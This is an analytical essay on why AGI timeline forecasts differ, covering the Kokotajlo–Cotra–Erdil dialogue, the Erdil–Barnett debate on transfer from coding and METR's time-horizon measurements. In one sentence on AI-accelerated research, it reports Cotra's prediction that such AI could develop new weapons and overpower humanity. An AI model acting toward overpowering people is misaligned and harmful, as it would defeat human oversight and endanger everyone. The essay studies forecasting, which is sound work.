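80,000 Hours thinks the robot requirement makes the Metaculus test too strict for anyone who cares about remote work or science. It also thinks the test is too lenient, because an AI could pass without being able to work independently for long periods or have a new scientific idea. Metaculus forecasters can therefore predict 2033 and LEAP forecasters 2050 without disagreeing about desk work, even though only the Metaculus test includes a robot.

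When the research group Epoch AI reviewed and weighted a set of AGI forecasts, it warned that they "forecast slightly different things". The things Samotsvety and Metaculus forecast differ more than slightly.

### Who chooses to forecast AGI

Metaculus users are volunteers, and 80,000 Hours thinks they are unusually interested in AI. It says the same of Samotsvety, whose members had engaged with the subject much more deeply than the XPT superforecasters. People who expect AI to matter soon are more likely to spend their free time forecasting it. Such selection would produce the order of the 2022 medians, with Metaculus earliest and the superforecasters latest.

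Selection among Metaculus forecasters makes their median a poor guide to what forecasters in general believe. It isn't evidence that forecasts differ because forecasters are predicting different capabilities, though, since people who give early dates because they expect fast progress disagree with others about the speed of progress.

The least AI-minded group isn't necessarily the most reliable either. The XPT superforecasters knew less about AI, and Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress by more than AI experts had. Superforecasters' median was 14 years later than the experts' in the 2022 tournament, but on LEAP's definition in 2026 it was three years earlier.

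## Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil on automating remote work

In 2023 Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil each gave a date for when AI could replace 99% of the jobs that people were then doing fully remotely. Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI at the time, Cotra at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and Erdil at Epoch AI. Each had spent at least hundreds of hours studying AI timelines. Oliver Habryka's *AI Timelines* (2023) is the three-hour written dialogue in which they tried to work out why their dates for the same milestone differed.

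| Forecaster | Median | Calendar year |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 4 years | 2027 |
| Cotra | 13 years | 2036 |
| Erdil | 40 years | 2063 |

The forecasts from Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil are close to a direct test of whether forecasts differ because forecasters are predicting different capabilities. Unlike the Metaculus crowd and the XPT superforecasters, these three answered exactly the same question, and they could ask each other what they meant by it. They also knew the same arguments and much the same evidence. If different capabilities explained the disagreement, their dates should have been close together, but they were 36 years apart.

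The three forecasters didn't have exactly the same information. Kokotajlo had to be careful about secrecy at OpenAI, and he held back his ideas on how to overcome the weaknesses of current algorithms. The three also made different allowances for a deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo assumed that governments and companies would delay AI by no more than a year, while Cotra included regulation and corporate caution among many things that might slow progress. Neither difference seems large enough to explain a gap of decades between their forecasts.

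### Why Kokotajlo and Cotra differed

Kokotajlo and Cotra started from the same kind of model, which Cotra had built and the researcher Tom Davidson had extended. The forecaster estimates how much computing power it would take to train an AI that can do the work, lowers that figure over time as algorithms improve, and finds the year when someone could afford the training. Kokotajlo's estimate of the computing power needed was a few orders of magnitude (factors of ten) lower than Cotra's. He explained that he put less weight on comparisons with the human brain and doubted that AI needs long training to do long tasks.

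The second reason is how long feedback takes. Someone balancing a broom on its end finds out in less than a second whether a movement worked, but someone running a company may wait months or years. If an AI has to practise on whole tasks, learning to run a company will take far more computation than learning to balance a broom. Kokotajlo thought that adding a little practice on long tasks to a lot of short practice would be enough. He suggested 100 trillion short pieces of training data and at most 100 million tasks lasting a million seconds (about 12 days) each. Those long tasks add up to 100 trillion seconds. If a short piece represents about one second, they would at most double the amount of training, whereas making every piece a 12-day task would multiply it by a million.

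By the time of the dialogue, Cotra had accepted both points. She now thought the default path was a language model trained on short tasks, plus some tinkering, and she called this the biggest change in her timelines. She and Kokotajlo had settled much of an old disagreement, but their forecasts were still nine years apart.

The remaining disagreement was mostly about how much more scale and tinkering AI would need. Cotra thought language models were poor at learning unfamiliar things from a few examples and behaved erratically when given strange or hostile inputs. She didn't think either weakness would stop AI from transforming the economy, but she expected both to cause many small problems that would take time to fix. Kokotajlo replied that AI agents could notice their errors and recover from them. He thought he and Cotra agreed qualitatively but disagreed quantitatively, and she said this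 was basically right.

They also differed over how long it takes to turn an impressive model into something useful. Cotra said the AI products of 2023 were about as good as she had expected those of 2021 to be. Kokotajlo accepted that he had been too optimistic about this, but thought it called for a correction of only a few years. He argued that an AI company can use a rough tool for its own research long before the tool is fit for the public, and he expected AI to do much of the remaining tinkering itself.

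This led to an argument about Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. Kokotajlo thought the other two were treating it as a multiplier on the whole forecast, whereas he would add about three years. He thought the law applies when someone imagines a series of steps and underestimates each one, but not when someone extends a trend, since nobody halves the slope of a graph of solar power prices to allow for unforeseen delays. He could easily picture the milestone arriving in 2025 and had already doubled the wait to get 2027.

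According to Habryka's summary, the disagreements over products and the supply of computing power probably explain "some but not most" of the gap between Kokotajlo and Cotra. Neither Kokotajlo nor Cotra estimated the share.

### How 25 percentage points became nine years

The disagreement was probably smaller than their medians suggest. In 2023, AI companies were still spending little enough on training that they could scale up quickly just by spending more. Cotra expected this to last another three or four years, until a single training run cost tens of billions of dollars. After that, more computing power would require new data centres and chip factories, and progress would slow.

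Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not that AI would reach the milestone while scaling was still easy, while Cotra put the chance at about 25%. Their probabilities for about four years out were therefore roughly 50% and 25%. Cotra expected slower progress after that, so her forecast took another nine years to reach about 50%. Habryka suggested during the dialogue that this might exaggerate their disagreement.

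Cotra said it was hard to argue about 25% versus 50%, since the difference amounted to one bit of evidence that one of them saw and the other didn't. The difference is actually about 1.6 bits (odds of 1 to 3 versus 1 to 1), but two careful people can still differ by that much without being able to say why. Here, that difference moved the median from 2027 to 2036.

### Erdil's doubts about the model

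Erdil's doubts about Davidson's kind of model seem to explain most of the gap between him and Cotra. Erdil had worked on newer versions of the model, and he said that if he fully accepted this kind of model, his answer on remote jobs would more or less match Cotra's. But he gave only a 50% chance that in 30 years he would think the model had captured all or most of what mattered. If scaling up computing power turned out not to be enough, he saw no other clear path to AGI and expected a much longer wait.

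His forecast is therefore roughly an average of two others. If C(t) is Cotra's chance of reaching the milestone within t years, and N(t) is the chance if the model is badly wrong, then Erdil's chance is

E(t) = 0.5 × C(t) + 0.5 × N(t)

Cotra gives the milestone a 50% chance of arriving within 13 years, so Erdil should give it at least 25%. He reaches 50% only at 40 years. If Cotra's chance had risen to 85% by that point, for example, N would be 15%. Giving the model only half the weight can therefore move the median from 13 years to 40 if the alternative is slow. By Erdil's own account, this doubt explains nearly all of his 27-year gap with Cotra. It also gives his forecast a long tail, with a one-in-three chance that the milestone takes more than 75 years and a one-in-five chance that it takes more than 175.

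Erdil's doubt came partly from a general wariness of arguments with extreme conclusions. He said that people can tell a compelling story for explosive change and another against it, and that he didn't trust himself to judge between them. Kokotajlo thought that building models and debating them with people who disagree was a better guide to the truth than how strange a conclusion seemed.

Erdil also argued that AI in 2023 showed nothing like the flexibility of people, who evolved to hunt on the savannah and can still learn to run companies. He expected AI to become very good at some things over the next ten years while failing bizarrely at others, which would keep it from replacing people throughout the economy. Cotra agreed that AI was unlikely to learn that flexibly within a few years, but thought this mattered less because companies could train AI directly on the work they wanted done.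 She compared such an AI to a grizzly bear, whose instincts make it excellent at catching salmon. She thought an AI with similarly strong instincts for coding could speed up AI research even if it couldn't pick up an unrelated job.

The three also forecast the year in which humanity or its descendants would use 1,000 times as much energy as in 2023. Erdil's median was 2177, according to a chart label in *AI Timelines*. Kokotajlo expected AGI around 2027, superintelligence within a year and a self-replicating robot economy within three more years, which puts his date at about 2031 or shortly after.

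| Forecaster | Remote jobs | 1,000 times the energy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2027 | About 2031 | 4 years |
| Erdil | 2063 | 2177 | 114 years |

Kokotajlo and Erdil each gave a date for both milestones. The choice of question accounts for about 24% of the variance in these four dates, the choice of forecaster for about 56%, and the two forecasters' disagreement about the time between the milestones for the remaining 20%. These shares can't be applied to forecasters in general, because Kokotajlo and Erdil were the two extremes and the date of 2177 outweighs the others. The energy milestone also partly depends on deployment, since reaching it requires building power plants. But the table does show that two forecasters can disagree even more about the time from automating desk work to transforming the physical economy than about when desk work will be automated.

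### The weaker endpoint

Cotra suspected that she and Kokotajlo sometimes had different milestones in mind. She said that he generally wanted to focus on a weaker endpoint than she did, because of views about society that she didn't share. This could explain part of the gap between their AGI dates when each uses their own definition, but it explains much less of the nine-year gap here. Cotra thought that answering the same question about remote jobs had largely removed the problem, although it was hard to remove completely.

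Cotra and Erdil also discussed how much definitions matter, and their answers depended on how fast they expected progress to be. In Erdil's median future, AI meets different definitions of AGI at different times, so it can pass for human in casual conversation and still be unable to do an ordinary job. Cotra expected AI to meet all the plausible definitions within a few years of each other, whenever that happened. Someone who expects fast progress will therefore think the choice of definition matters little, while someone who expects slow progress may think it changes the forecast by decades. How much of the spread in forecasts comes from definitions thus depends partly on the disagreement about speed.

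Kokotajlo and Erdil later looked for a narrower question to bet on. Kokotajlo has many ideas for machine-learning experiments but doesn't write code, so he asked when AI assistants would be able to build and run most of them in place of human engineers. In a comment under *AI Timelines*, he wrote that he thought this would probably happen within four years and that Erdil thought it probably wouldn't within 15, and he asked Erdil to confirm this. If his summary was accurate, they were at least 11 years apart on a milestone entirely within software, where they should nearly agree if the domain explanation is right.

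### What would have changed their minds

Near the end of the dialogue, Kokotajlo wrote a six-stage scenario that ended with superintelligent AI in late 2026. It was a thought experiment, about a year faster than his median forecast. Each forecaster first gave their chance of AGI by 2027, then said what that chance would become as each stage happened on schedule.

| Stage | Development | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
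|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1 (early 2024) | A better model than GPT-4, able to operate a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| 2 (mid to late 2024) | A general assistant that can work in the background | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3 (early 2025) | A larger model that plays some new games decently at the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4 (mid to late 2025) | Millions treat AI as a coworker, and researchers at AI companies are about twice as productive | 90% | 75% | 30% |
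| 5 (early 2026) | AI does basically all the work of AI research | 95% | 87% | 95% |

At stage 4, Erdil would still have been less confident than Kokotajlo was at the start. But between the start and stage 4, their odds would have risen by similar factors: 9 for Kokotajlo, 12 for Cotra and about 7 for Erdil. So the three roughly agreed on how strongly these developments would count in favour of early AGI, and most of their disagreement was there from the start.

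Erdil's jump from 30% to 95% at stage 5 is the exception, and it came from how he read the description. He took it to mean an AI that could do basically all the work of running an AI company, which he would already call AGI. He said that if the AI could do the research but not the company's other work, he might raise his estimate only slightly or not at all.

Cotra and Erdil would also have shortened their timelines if AI had shown it could learn flexibly. One example in the dialogue was an AI trained on several kinds of video game that became decent at an entirely different kind after about an hour of play. Erdil said seeing this in 2025 would change his view substantially and bring his timelines closer to Cotra's. Cotra's timelines would have moved closer to Kokotajlo's.

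Kokotajlo revisited the scenario in 2026 and judged that the world was roughly at stage 4, several months late. By the 2023 numbers, Erdil should then have given AGI a 30% chance of arriving within about two and a half years. Erdil replied that his estimate was not that high and that he could no longer remember how he had interpreted stage 4. He had warned in 2023 that the stages were too vague to judge. He said progress had been faster than he expected, but closer to the 75th or 80th percentile of his old forecast than to the 90th or above, the level that would have justified 30%. Other commenters placed the world somewhere between stages 3 and 4.

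### How much of the gap lasted

In early 2025, Kokotajlo reported that his median for AGI was still 2027. Cotra said her timelines had become substantially shorter because AI agents had improved almost twice as fast as she expected on tasks lasting a few hours. She described her view as close to that of Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who had placed his own at the geometric mean of her 2023 forecast and Kokotajlo's, which is √(4 × 13), or about seven years. Erdil reported that he had moved from 40 years to 30.

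The gap between Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts had therefore shrunk from 36 years to about 28, mostly because Erdil had moved his date earlier. But Erdil's expected wait had gone from ten times as long as Kokotajlo's in 2023 to more than ten times as long by early 2025, because Kokotajlo's date had stayed the same while time passed.

Erdil's reasons for moving his forecast by only ten years show how people can draw different conclusions from the same evidence. In 2023 he expected individual AI companies to earn around $30 billion a year in ten years' time. By early 2025 that looked far too slow, and Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $47 billion by May 2026. Erdil accepted that revenue was growing faster than he had expected. But he gave more weight to AI's ability to stay coherent and act independently over long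 periods, which he thought was still improving about as fast as he had expected.

In April 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Erdil when AI could replace a remote worker. Erdil said around 2045, and specified that he meant everything a person can do remotely, according to Patel in *AGI is still 30 years away* (2025). That is about ten years earlier than his other answer that year to almost the same question, so his median is best read as a rough estimate. He argued partly that full automation requires many separate skills, several of which AI still lacked.

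Tamay Besiroglu, Erdil's co-founder at a company that aims to automate work, told Patel that his answer depended on whether the AI had to do everything or only most things. If it had to do everything, his forecast would be about five years, or 20%, shorter than Erdil's. Both versions cover remote work and differ only in how much the AI must be able to do.

### Fifteen forecasts on roughly one definition

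*How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, makes a wider comparison and contains the chart behind *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*. It tracks 13 individuals, the Metaculus community and FutureSearch itself, all of which had published at least two precise forecasts with ranges of uncertainty. The common milestone is AI that can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people.

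The April 2026 chart spans 2026 to 2046 and lists Kokotajlo first and Erdil last, so their medians are up to 20 years apart even with physical work excluded. In 2023 they were 36 years apart, and Cotra was between them then too.

Most of the forecasters moved to earlier dates between 2023 and early 2025, although Besiroglu did not. During 2025, Kokotajlo, his colleague Eli Lifland, Dario Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community all moved to later dates, and only Benjamin Todd moved to an earlier one. Forecasts generally moved earlier again in early 2026. Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the software forecasts she had made that January already seemed much too conservative by March.

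Forecasters who revise their forecasts in the same direction at the same time are probably responding to the same news about the same technology. But if their forecasts start far apart and shift in parallel, they will still disagree. In July 2026 Wiblin still listed four unresolved questions that divide people who expect AGI soon from people who don't, including why AI does so much better on tidy tasks than on messy ones.

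Some of the 20 years may still come from definitions. FutureSearch admits it is "a bit of a stretch" to say that some of the forecasters use its definition, and says it included anyone it judged close enough. Hassabis's standard of matching Einstein is much higher than doing most cognitive work, and neither of the long-running Metaculus questions is about work. The mid-2028 median that the AI Futures Project published for Kokotajlo that spring was for software engineering alone. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt, who is also on the chart, roughly doubled his probability that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, to just under 30%.

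The stretching matters most for the forecasts at the ends of the chart. Erdil's 2045 forecast was for automating everything that people do remotely, a higher threshold than "most purely cognitive labor". If FutureSearch used a date like that, applying the same definition to everyone would bring him closer to the others. The 2023 dialogue is still better evidence of how much forecasters disagree about a single milestone, although it involved only three people.

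### Three people and the last 1%

Habryka invited Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil because they disagreed, so their 36-year gap isn't evidence of how much forecasters typically disagree. Choosing people who work together would have made disagreement look small, since Erdil and Besiroglu were only about five years apart once they had agreed on "literally everything". The dialogue shows that forecasts can remain decades apart even when forecasters answer the same question, have studied it for hundreds of hours and discuss it at length. It doesn't show that most of the spread in public forecasts would remain under those conditions. FutureSearch didn't choose its forecasters for their disagreements, but they all follow AI closely enough to publish repeated forecasts.

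The question about remote jobs can also be read in different ways. It asks when AI could replace the workers, not when employers would replace them, and one participant in the discussion under *AI Timelines* had to point this out to a reader. In the same discussion, Kokotajlo paraphrased the milestone as 99% of remote tasks, although the question was about jobs. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the forecast date differed by 69 years depending on whether the question asked about occupations or tasks.

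People can also disagree about how demanding 99% is. One reader argued that it must include software projects that take a skilled person a week, and that AI wouldn't manage those within four years without better long-term memory and a better way of exploring problems by trial and error. Kokotajlo agreed that AGI needed progress on both, but he expected significant progress within one to three years. They still disagreed about timing, even after spelling out the requirements.

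In the conference survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the median wait for 99% of paid tasks was twice the wait for 90%, which gives a rough idea of how much the last few percent could matter. If Kokotajlo had been thinking of about 90% of remote jobs, and correcting this had doubled his wait too, his date would have moved from 2027 to 2031. That is still five years before Cotra's and 32 years before Erdil's.

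## Whether progress in coding carries over to other work

Erdil defended his late dates again in March 2025, against his colleague Matthew Barnett, in the Epoch AI podcast episode *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?* (2025). They debated when the American economy would grow by more than 5% a year, over twice its recent rate, for a couple of years in a row. Erdil's median was about 2060, and Barnett's was 2035–40.

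Erdil and Barnett agreed on much besides the milestone, including that the AI models of the time were superb at competitive programming but bad at much simpler things. When Barnett tried to get an AI agent to do routine tasks on his computer, it kept rereading the same page or failing to find the button for the next one, though he thought a chatbot could probably have explained where to click.

Erdil expected little transfer from mathematics and code to the rest of the economy, while Barnett expected more. In the narrow sense, transfer means that training a model on one kind of work makes it better at another. In a looser sense, it also includes cases where a method that worked in one domain works in the next once someone has gathered the right data.

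Their dates were decades apart largely because only Barnett expected AI's weak abilities to catch up soon. This is a technical disagreement about how AI would progress in different domains, and agreeing on definitions wouldn't settle it.

### Erdil's argument

Erdil starts from how quickly AI mastered mathematics and programming. In about five years, models went from worse than nearly any human programmer to among the best in the world at programming contests.

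He argues that the economy depends mostly on other abilities, such as carrying out a plan, changing it when circumstances change, and doing simple things competently. Mathematicians earn a tiny share of all wages. Science may depend on mathematics, but it also depends on hundreds of other things, so automating mathematics alone wouldn't speed it up much.

His third premise is that these ordinary abilities are harder to automate. This is a form of Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find difficult, such as chess, can be easier to automate than tasks nearly everyone does without thinking, such as picking up a cup. The usual explanation is that perception and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is much more recent.

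Erdil adds that if people differ little at something, evolution has probably optimised it, and AI will take longer to match them. People differ enormously at chess. Chess programs needed about 100,000 times more computing power and software efficiency combined to go from the level of a middling club player to that of a world champion. People differ far less in how much food they need to stay alive. Barnett accepts the argument and suggests assembling IKEA furniture as a good test for AI, since most people can do it and few are much better at it than others.

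The fourth premise is that AI was improving much more slowly at these abilities than at mathematics. Erdil's main example was Anthropic's model Claude, which took about 72 hours to get out of an early cave in a Pokémon game, although its training data included plenty of walkthroughs. When something unexpected happened, models often concluded that the game was broken. He also described a puzzle by Colin Fraser, who writes about the limits of language models. One of 16 numbered files contains a password, and each file the model opens costs it a dollar. Under the rules, if a file is empty, every lower-numbered file is empty too. The password must be in the last file, but even models built for complex reasoning opened files at random.

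Erdil concludes that success at mathematics and code is weak evidence about when the other abilities will arrive. Because he has no clear trend to extend, he uses a rough estimate of how much computation evolution might have needed to produce them. This gives him about a 15% chance of AI that matches the human brain by 2030, with a long tail of much later dates.

Moravec's paradox alone doesn't support Erdil's conclusion that the delay will last decades. The paradox is only that some abilities are harder than others, and a harder ability could improve just as fast as an easier one and arrive a few years later. Erdil also needs the fourth premise, that agency and common sense are improving much more slowly. In the debate, he supported it with a handful of examples from early 2025. Most of the measurements below bear on that premise.

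### Barnett's reply

Barnett answered that AI keeps mastering whole domains. It mastered games such as Go and StarCraft in the late 2010s and language in the early 2020s, and by 2025 it was mastering mathematics and reasoning. He said that if only three or four domains remain and the pattern continues, AI would be able to do everything in about 10 to 15 years.

Erdil replied that those three successes had required a billionfold increase in computing power, or an average of a thousandfold for each. He expected only a little more than another thousandfold increase by 2030, after which growth would have to slow. At that rate, there would be enough for one more success. Barnett called this a very good point. Erdil expected another advance as large as mathematical reasoning before 2030, but guessed it would be something other than agency, such as handling very long texts.

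They also disagreed about how many domains are left. Erdil thinks the list grows as AI improves, because each success exposes a weakness that nobody had paid attention to. Someone in 2010 could have said that only one or two problems remained, and would have been wrong.

Barnett's other evidence was how quickly AI had passed tests meant to be hard. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, models went from little better than guessing to beating the human experts within about a year. He admitted that his optimism was partly intuition. Before language models existed, he would not have expected a system trained to predict text to follow a long conversation unlike any in its training data. Because he had underestimated transfer once, he was inclined to expect more of it.

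Erdil and Barnett were closer on whether existing models could learn to be agents than their dates suggest. Erdil thought it over 80% likely that about a trillion words of records of AI carrying out plans could easily be enough to give existing models the agency they lacked, but nobody had such records. Barnett suggested recording people at work to get models started, then letting the models practise and training them on their successful attempts. Erdil called this probably the most promising approach, but he doubted that anyone could produce the training data soon and cheaply.

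Barnett called transfer a large crux of the debate, but part of the gap between his forecast and Erdil's comes from their different starting points. Before he knew much about AI, Erdil would have put economic growth of 30% a year about 200 years away, while Barnett would have said late this century. Both have since changed their forecasts a lot.

Barnett also suspects that people who expect AGI in two or three years are often thinking of very good reasoning. This only partly fits the domain explanation, because he thinks they also expect reasoning to be enough to transform science and medicine. Anyone who expects that disagrees with him about what reasoning can achieve, as well as about what AGI means.

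### Speeding up every domain at once

Someone could accept most of Erdil's argument and still expect AGI early because they think AI will speed up AI research. Much of that research consists of writing code and running experiments, which suits AI well. Companies can use AI to find better training methods, which should help with every kind of work, including work with robots. This argument requires only that faster research soon finds a way to train AI for tasks like assembling furniture, even if skill at coding doesn't carry over to them directly.

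Kokotajlo relied on a version of this argument in 2023, when he expected AI to do much of the remaining tinkering itself. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Cotra, who now works at the research nonprofit METR, predicts that the AI resulting from such a feedback loop could quickly develop new weapons and easily overpower humanity. Doing so would take abilities far beyond programming. Barnett doesn't use the argument. He and Erdil expect AI to transform the economy mainly by doing vast amounts of ordinary work.

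There is now some evidence for the first step. After 11 weeks at Anthropic, four METR researchers estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times and that METR credited AI with roughly 80% of the speed-up. The estimate is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It also comes from tasks that are easy to score, so it doesn't show whether AI is improving any faster at the abilities Erdil cares about.

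Erdil objects that research is a much broader job than it looks. An AI that could do all of a researcher's work would need to plan, keep track of a long project and notice its own mistakes, and by then it could probably do most other remote jobs too. An AI that can do only the well-defined parts will soon be waiting for experiments to finish. He illustrates the diminishing returns by noting that, although the Duke of Wellington said Napoleon's leadership was worth 40,000 soldiers, ten Napoleons in the same army would not have been worth 400,000.

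A little arithmetic shows how much depends on those bottlenecks. Suppose a capability is T years away at the old pace, and AI makes a share s of the remaining work go k times faster. The wait becomes

T × (1 − s + s/k)

If T is Erdil's 35 years and AI doubles the speed of all the work, the wait falls to 17.5 years, close to Barnett's range. If AI doubles the speed of only half the work, the wait is about 26 years, and even if it did that half instantly, 17.5 years would remain. Forecasters who expect an explosion of progress think that s, the share of the work AI speeds up, is close to 1 and that k, the size of the speedup, will keep rising. Erdil thinks s is much lower, at least until AI has the abilities in dispute.

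### How METR measures a time horizon

Much of the evidence on transfer uses METR's time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It doesn't measure how long the model itself takes, which is usually several times less.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Each AI model then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success, P, to the human time, t:

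P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t)))

Here h is the time horizon, t is the task length, and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and P is 50%. METR found an average β of about 0.6 on its original tasks. For an 80% chance of success, the odds must be 4 to 1, so e^(0.6 × log₂(h/t)) must equal 4. That happens when log₂(h/t) is about 2.3, which makes the task about a fifth as long as h. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found the same ratio in its data. If the curve also held at 99%, which METR hasn't measured, the tasks would have to be about 1/200 as long as h.

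A model with a two-hour horizon can therefore still fail at tasks that take a person two hours. GPT-5 has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for people new to the project, and someone who already knew the code would often be much faster.

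Critics think the tests are too artificial to show much about real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that computers score all the tasks, that none involves working with other agents and that few penalize mistakes. He also objects that the people who supplied the human times were a small, unrepresentative group. The data are thinnest for long tasks. METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks that January, but only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports a result of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours.

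### Software, mathematics, computer use and driving

All METR's original tasks came from software and research. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), Thomas Kwa and colleagues looked for similar trends in other fields. They took published scores from nine existing benchmarks, running no new experiments on the main ones, and estimated how long the questions would take a person, sometimes very roughly. For one set of mathematics problems, Kwa timed himself and got 24 out of 28 right.

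| Domain | 50% time horizon, early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software (METR's own tasks) | About 100 minutes | About 4 months |
| Contest mathematics | 50–200 minutes or more | About 3 months on practice papers for an American contest |
| Computer use (clicking through websites and programs) | 40–100 times shorter than in software and mathematics | Similar to software |
| Driving (Tesla's self-driving software) | Not directly comparable | About 20 months |

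The row on computer use supports Barnett's view. A horizon 50 times shorter is 5.6 doublings behind (log₂ 50), or just under two years at four months per doubling, which matches METR's own estimate of the lag. AI was much worse at using a computer than at writing code, as Moravec's paradox suggests, but it was improving about as fast. If a lag like that stays constant, abilities that seem out of reach now may be only a few years away.

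Some of the weakness also came from inaccurate mouse clicks. The OSWorld paper, which introduced one of the two computer-use tests, found them in over 75% of a sample of failures. The models had often planned the right steps but clicked in the wrong place. This fits Moravec's paradox, since accurate clicking depends on perception, but it counts against the idea that planning was the main obstacle.

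The evidence from driving supports Erdil's view. At these rates, the software horizon would grow about 33,000-fold in five years (15 doublings), while the driving horizon would grow eightfold (three doublings). The lag between them would get longer every year.

The driving figures are hard to interpret, though. METR counted an hour without the driver taking over as success at an hour-long task, and drivers may switch the software on only where they trust it. METR also thought Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, was probably far ahead of Tesla, but METR didn't have the data to include it. Tesla's software is also separate from the models that write code, so its slow progress is weak evidence about whether a model trained on code would learn to drive more easily.

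The same caution applies to the trends that support Barnett's view. AI may have improved at coding and computer use at similar rates because companies were spending more on both, not because progress in one helped the other. A forecaster who only wants a date can rely on the parallel trends without knowing their cause, but if the cause is spending, the trends could diverge when a company cuts its budget for one of the two skills.

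The selection of tests probably makes progress look more uniform than it is. Benchmarks are cheap to run and easy to score, which makes them easy to train for, and researchers may tend to build them where they expect progress soon. METR notes that the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and that these benchmarks barely test the main skills of either. It also took data from RLBench, a set of robot tasks, but its conclusions don't mention robots and cover only one kind of physical work, driving.

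### Harder tasks in 2026

By May 2026, METR was warning that its tests were too easy to reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Its new tests that November included much longer tasks and some with no clear right answer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on tasks with checkable answers were up to 27 hours and doubling about every 3.6 months.

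Models did much worse on tasks that need judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These results support Erdil's claim that skill at code can leave large gaps elsewhere, but the gaps appear within AI research itself. Designing a good test and optimising a program are parts of the same job that differ in how easily someone can check the answer. Companies train models by letting them practise and rewarding success, which works well when a computer can recognise success and badly when an expert needs weeks to judge it. Software, science and office work each include both kinds of task, so a table of dates by domain, like Wesney's, would miss the difference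 between them. However, Kinniment and colleagues also found models improving on the tasks that are hard to score, as Barnett would expect if judgment merely lags behind coding.

OpenAI has published figures on real work at the company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents finish research tasks without help:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
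| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents with time horizons of many hours on METR's tests still failed most of the two-to-four-hour tasks in an actual workplace. This favours Erdil's view, since performance fell a lot even between tidy software tasks and messy ones.

The speed of improvement favours Barnett. Between March and October, the odds of success rose by a factor of 2.8 on the shorter tasks and 3.6 on the longer ones. With METR's usual β of 0.6, that is 1.7 and 2.1 doublings of the time horizon in seven months, or one doubling every three to four months. The pace on METR's tests is about the same, so at these task lengths, performance on real work appears to lag performance on the tests by a gap that isn't growing.

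Ramez Naam reads the data differently in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, respectively 33 and 41 times shorter than estimates based on benchmarks. METR had expected some gap, because professionals who know a project work faster than the newcomers it timed, but it expected at most about a tenfold one. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicted. Both readings can be right, because agents may be getting better at finishing long tasks some of the time while remaining unreliable on short ones. Employers would need agents to be reliable before replacing workers with them.

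OpenAI's figures are also the closest of these measurements to office work, and they don't show coding ahead of other work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. OpenAI also reports 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. If coding skill carried over poorly, communication should have scored well below programming. The comparison is loose, because the programming tasks may have been harder and a mediocre message may pass where mediocre code would fail. The figures also come from an AI company, whose staff know how to get the most out of agents.

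Evidence on physical work is much weaker. One carmaker's driving data from 2025 can't show how soon a robot will assemble furniture, and none of METR's or OpenAI's newer results involve robots. The disagreement between Erdil and Barnett is therefore least settled for physical work, where Moravec's paradox predicts the longest delay.

### What would change both forecasts

Erdil said, as he had in 2023, that skill at unfamiliar video games would change his mind. He would be moved more by models becoming good at Pokémon games without having seen a walkthrough, or improving rapidly on a test of agency he trusted, than by further growth in AI companies' revenue. In either case, Barnett should also move his forecast earlier, because agency is one of the few domains he thinks are left.

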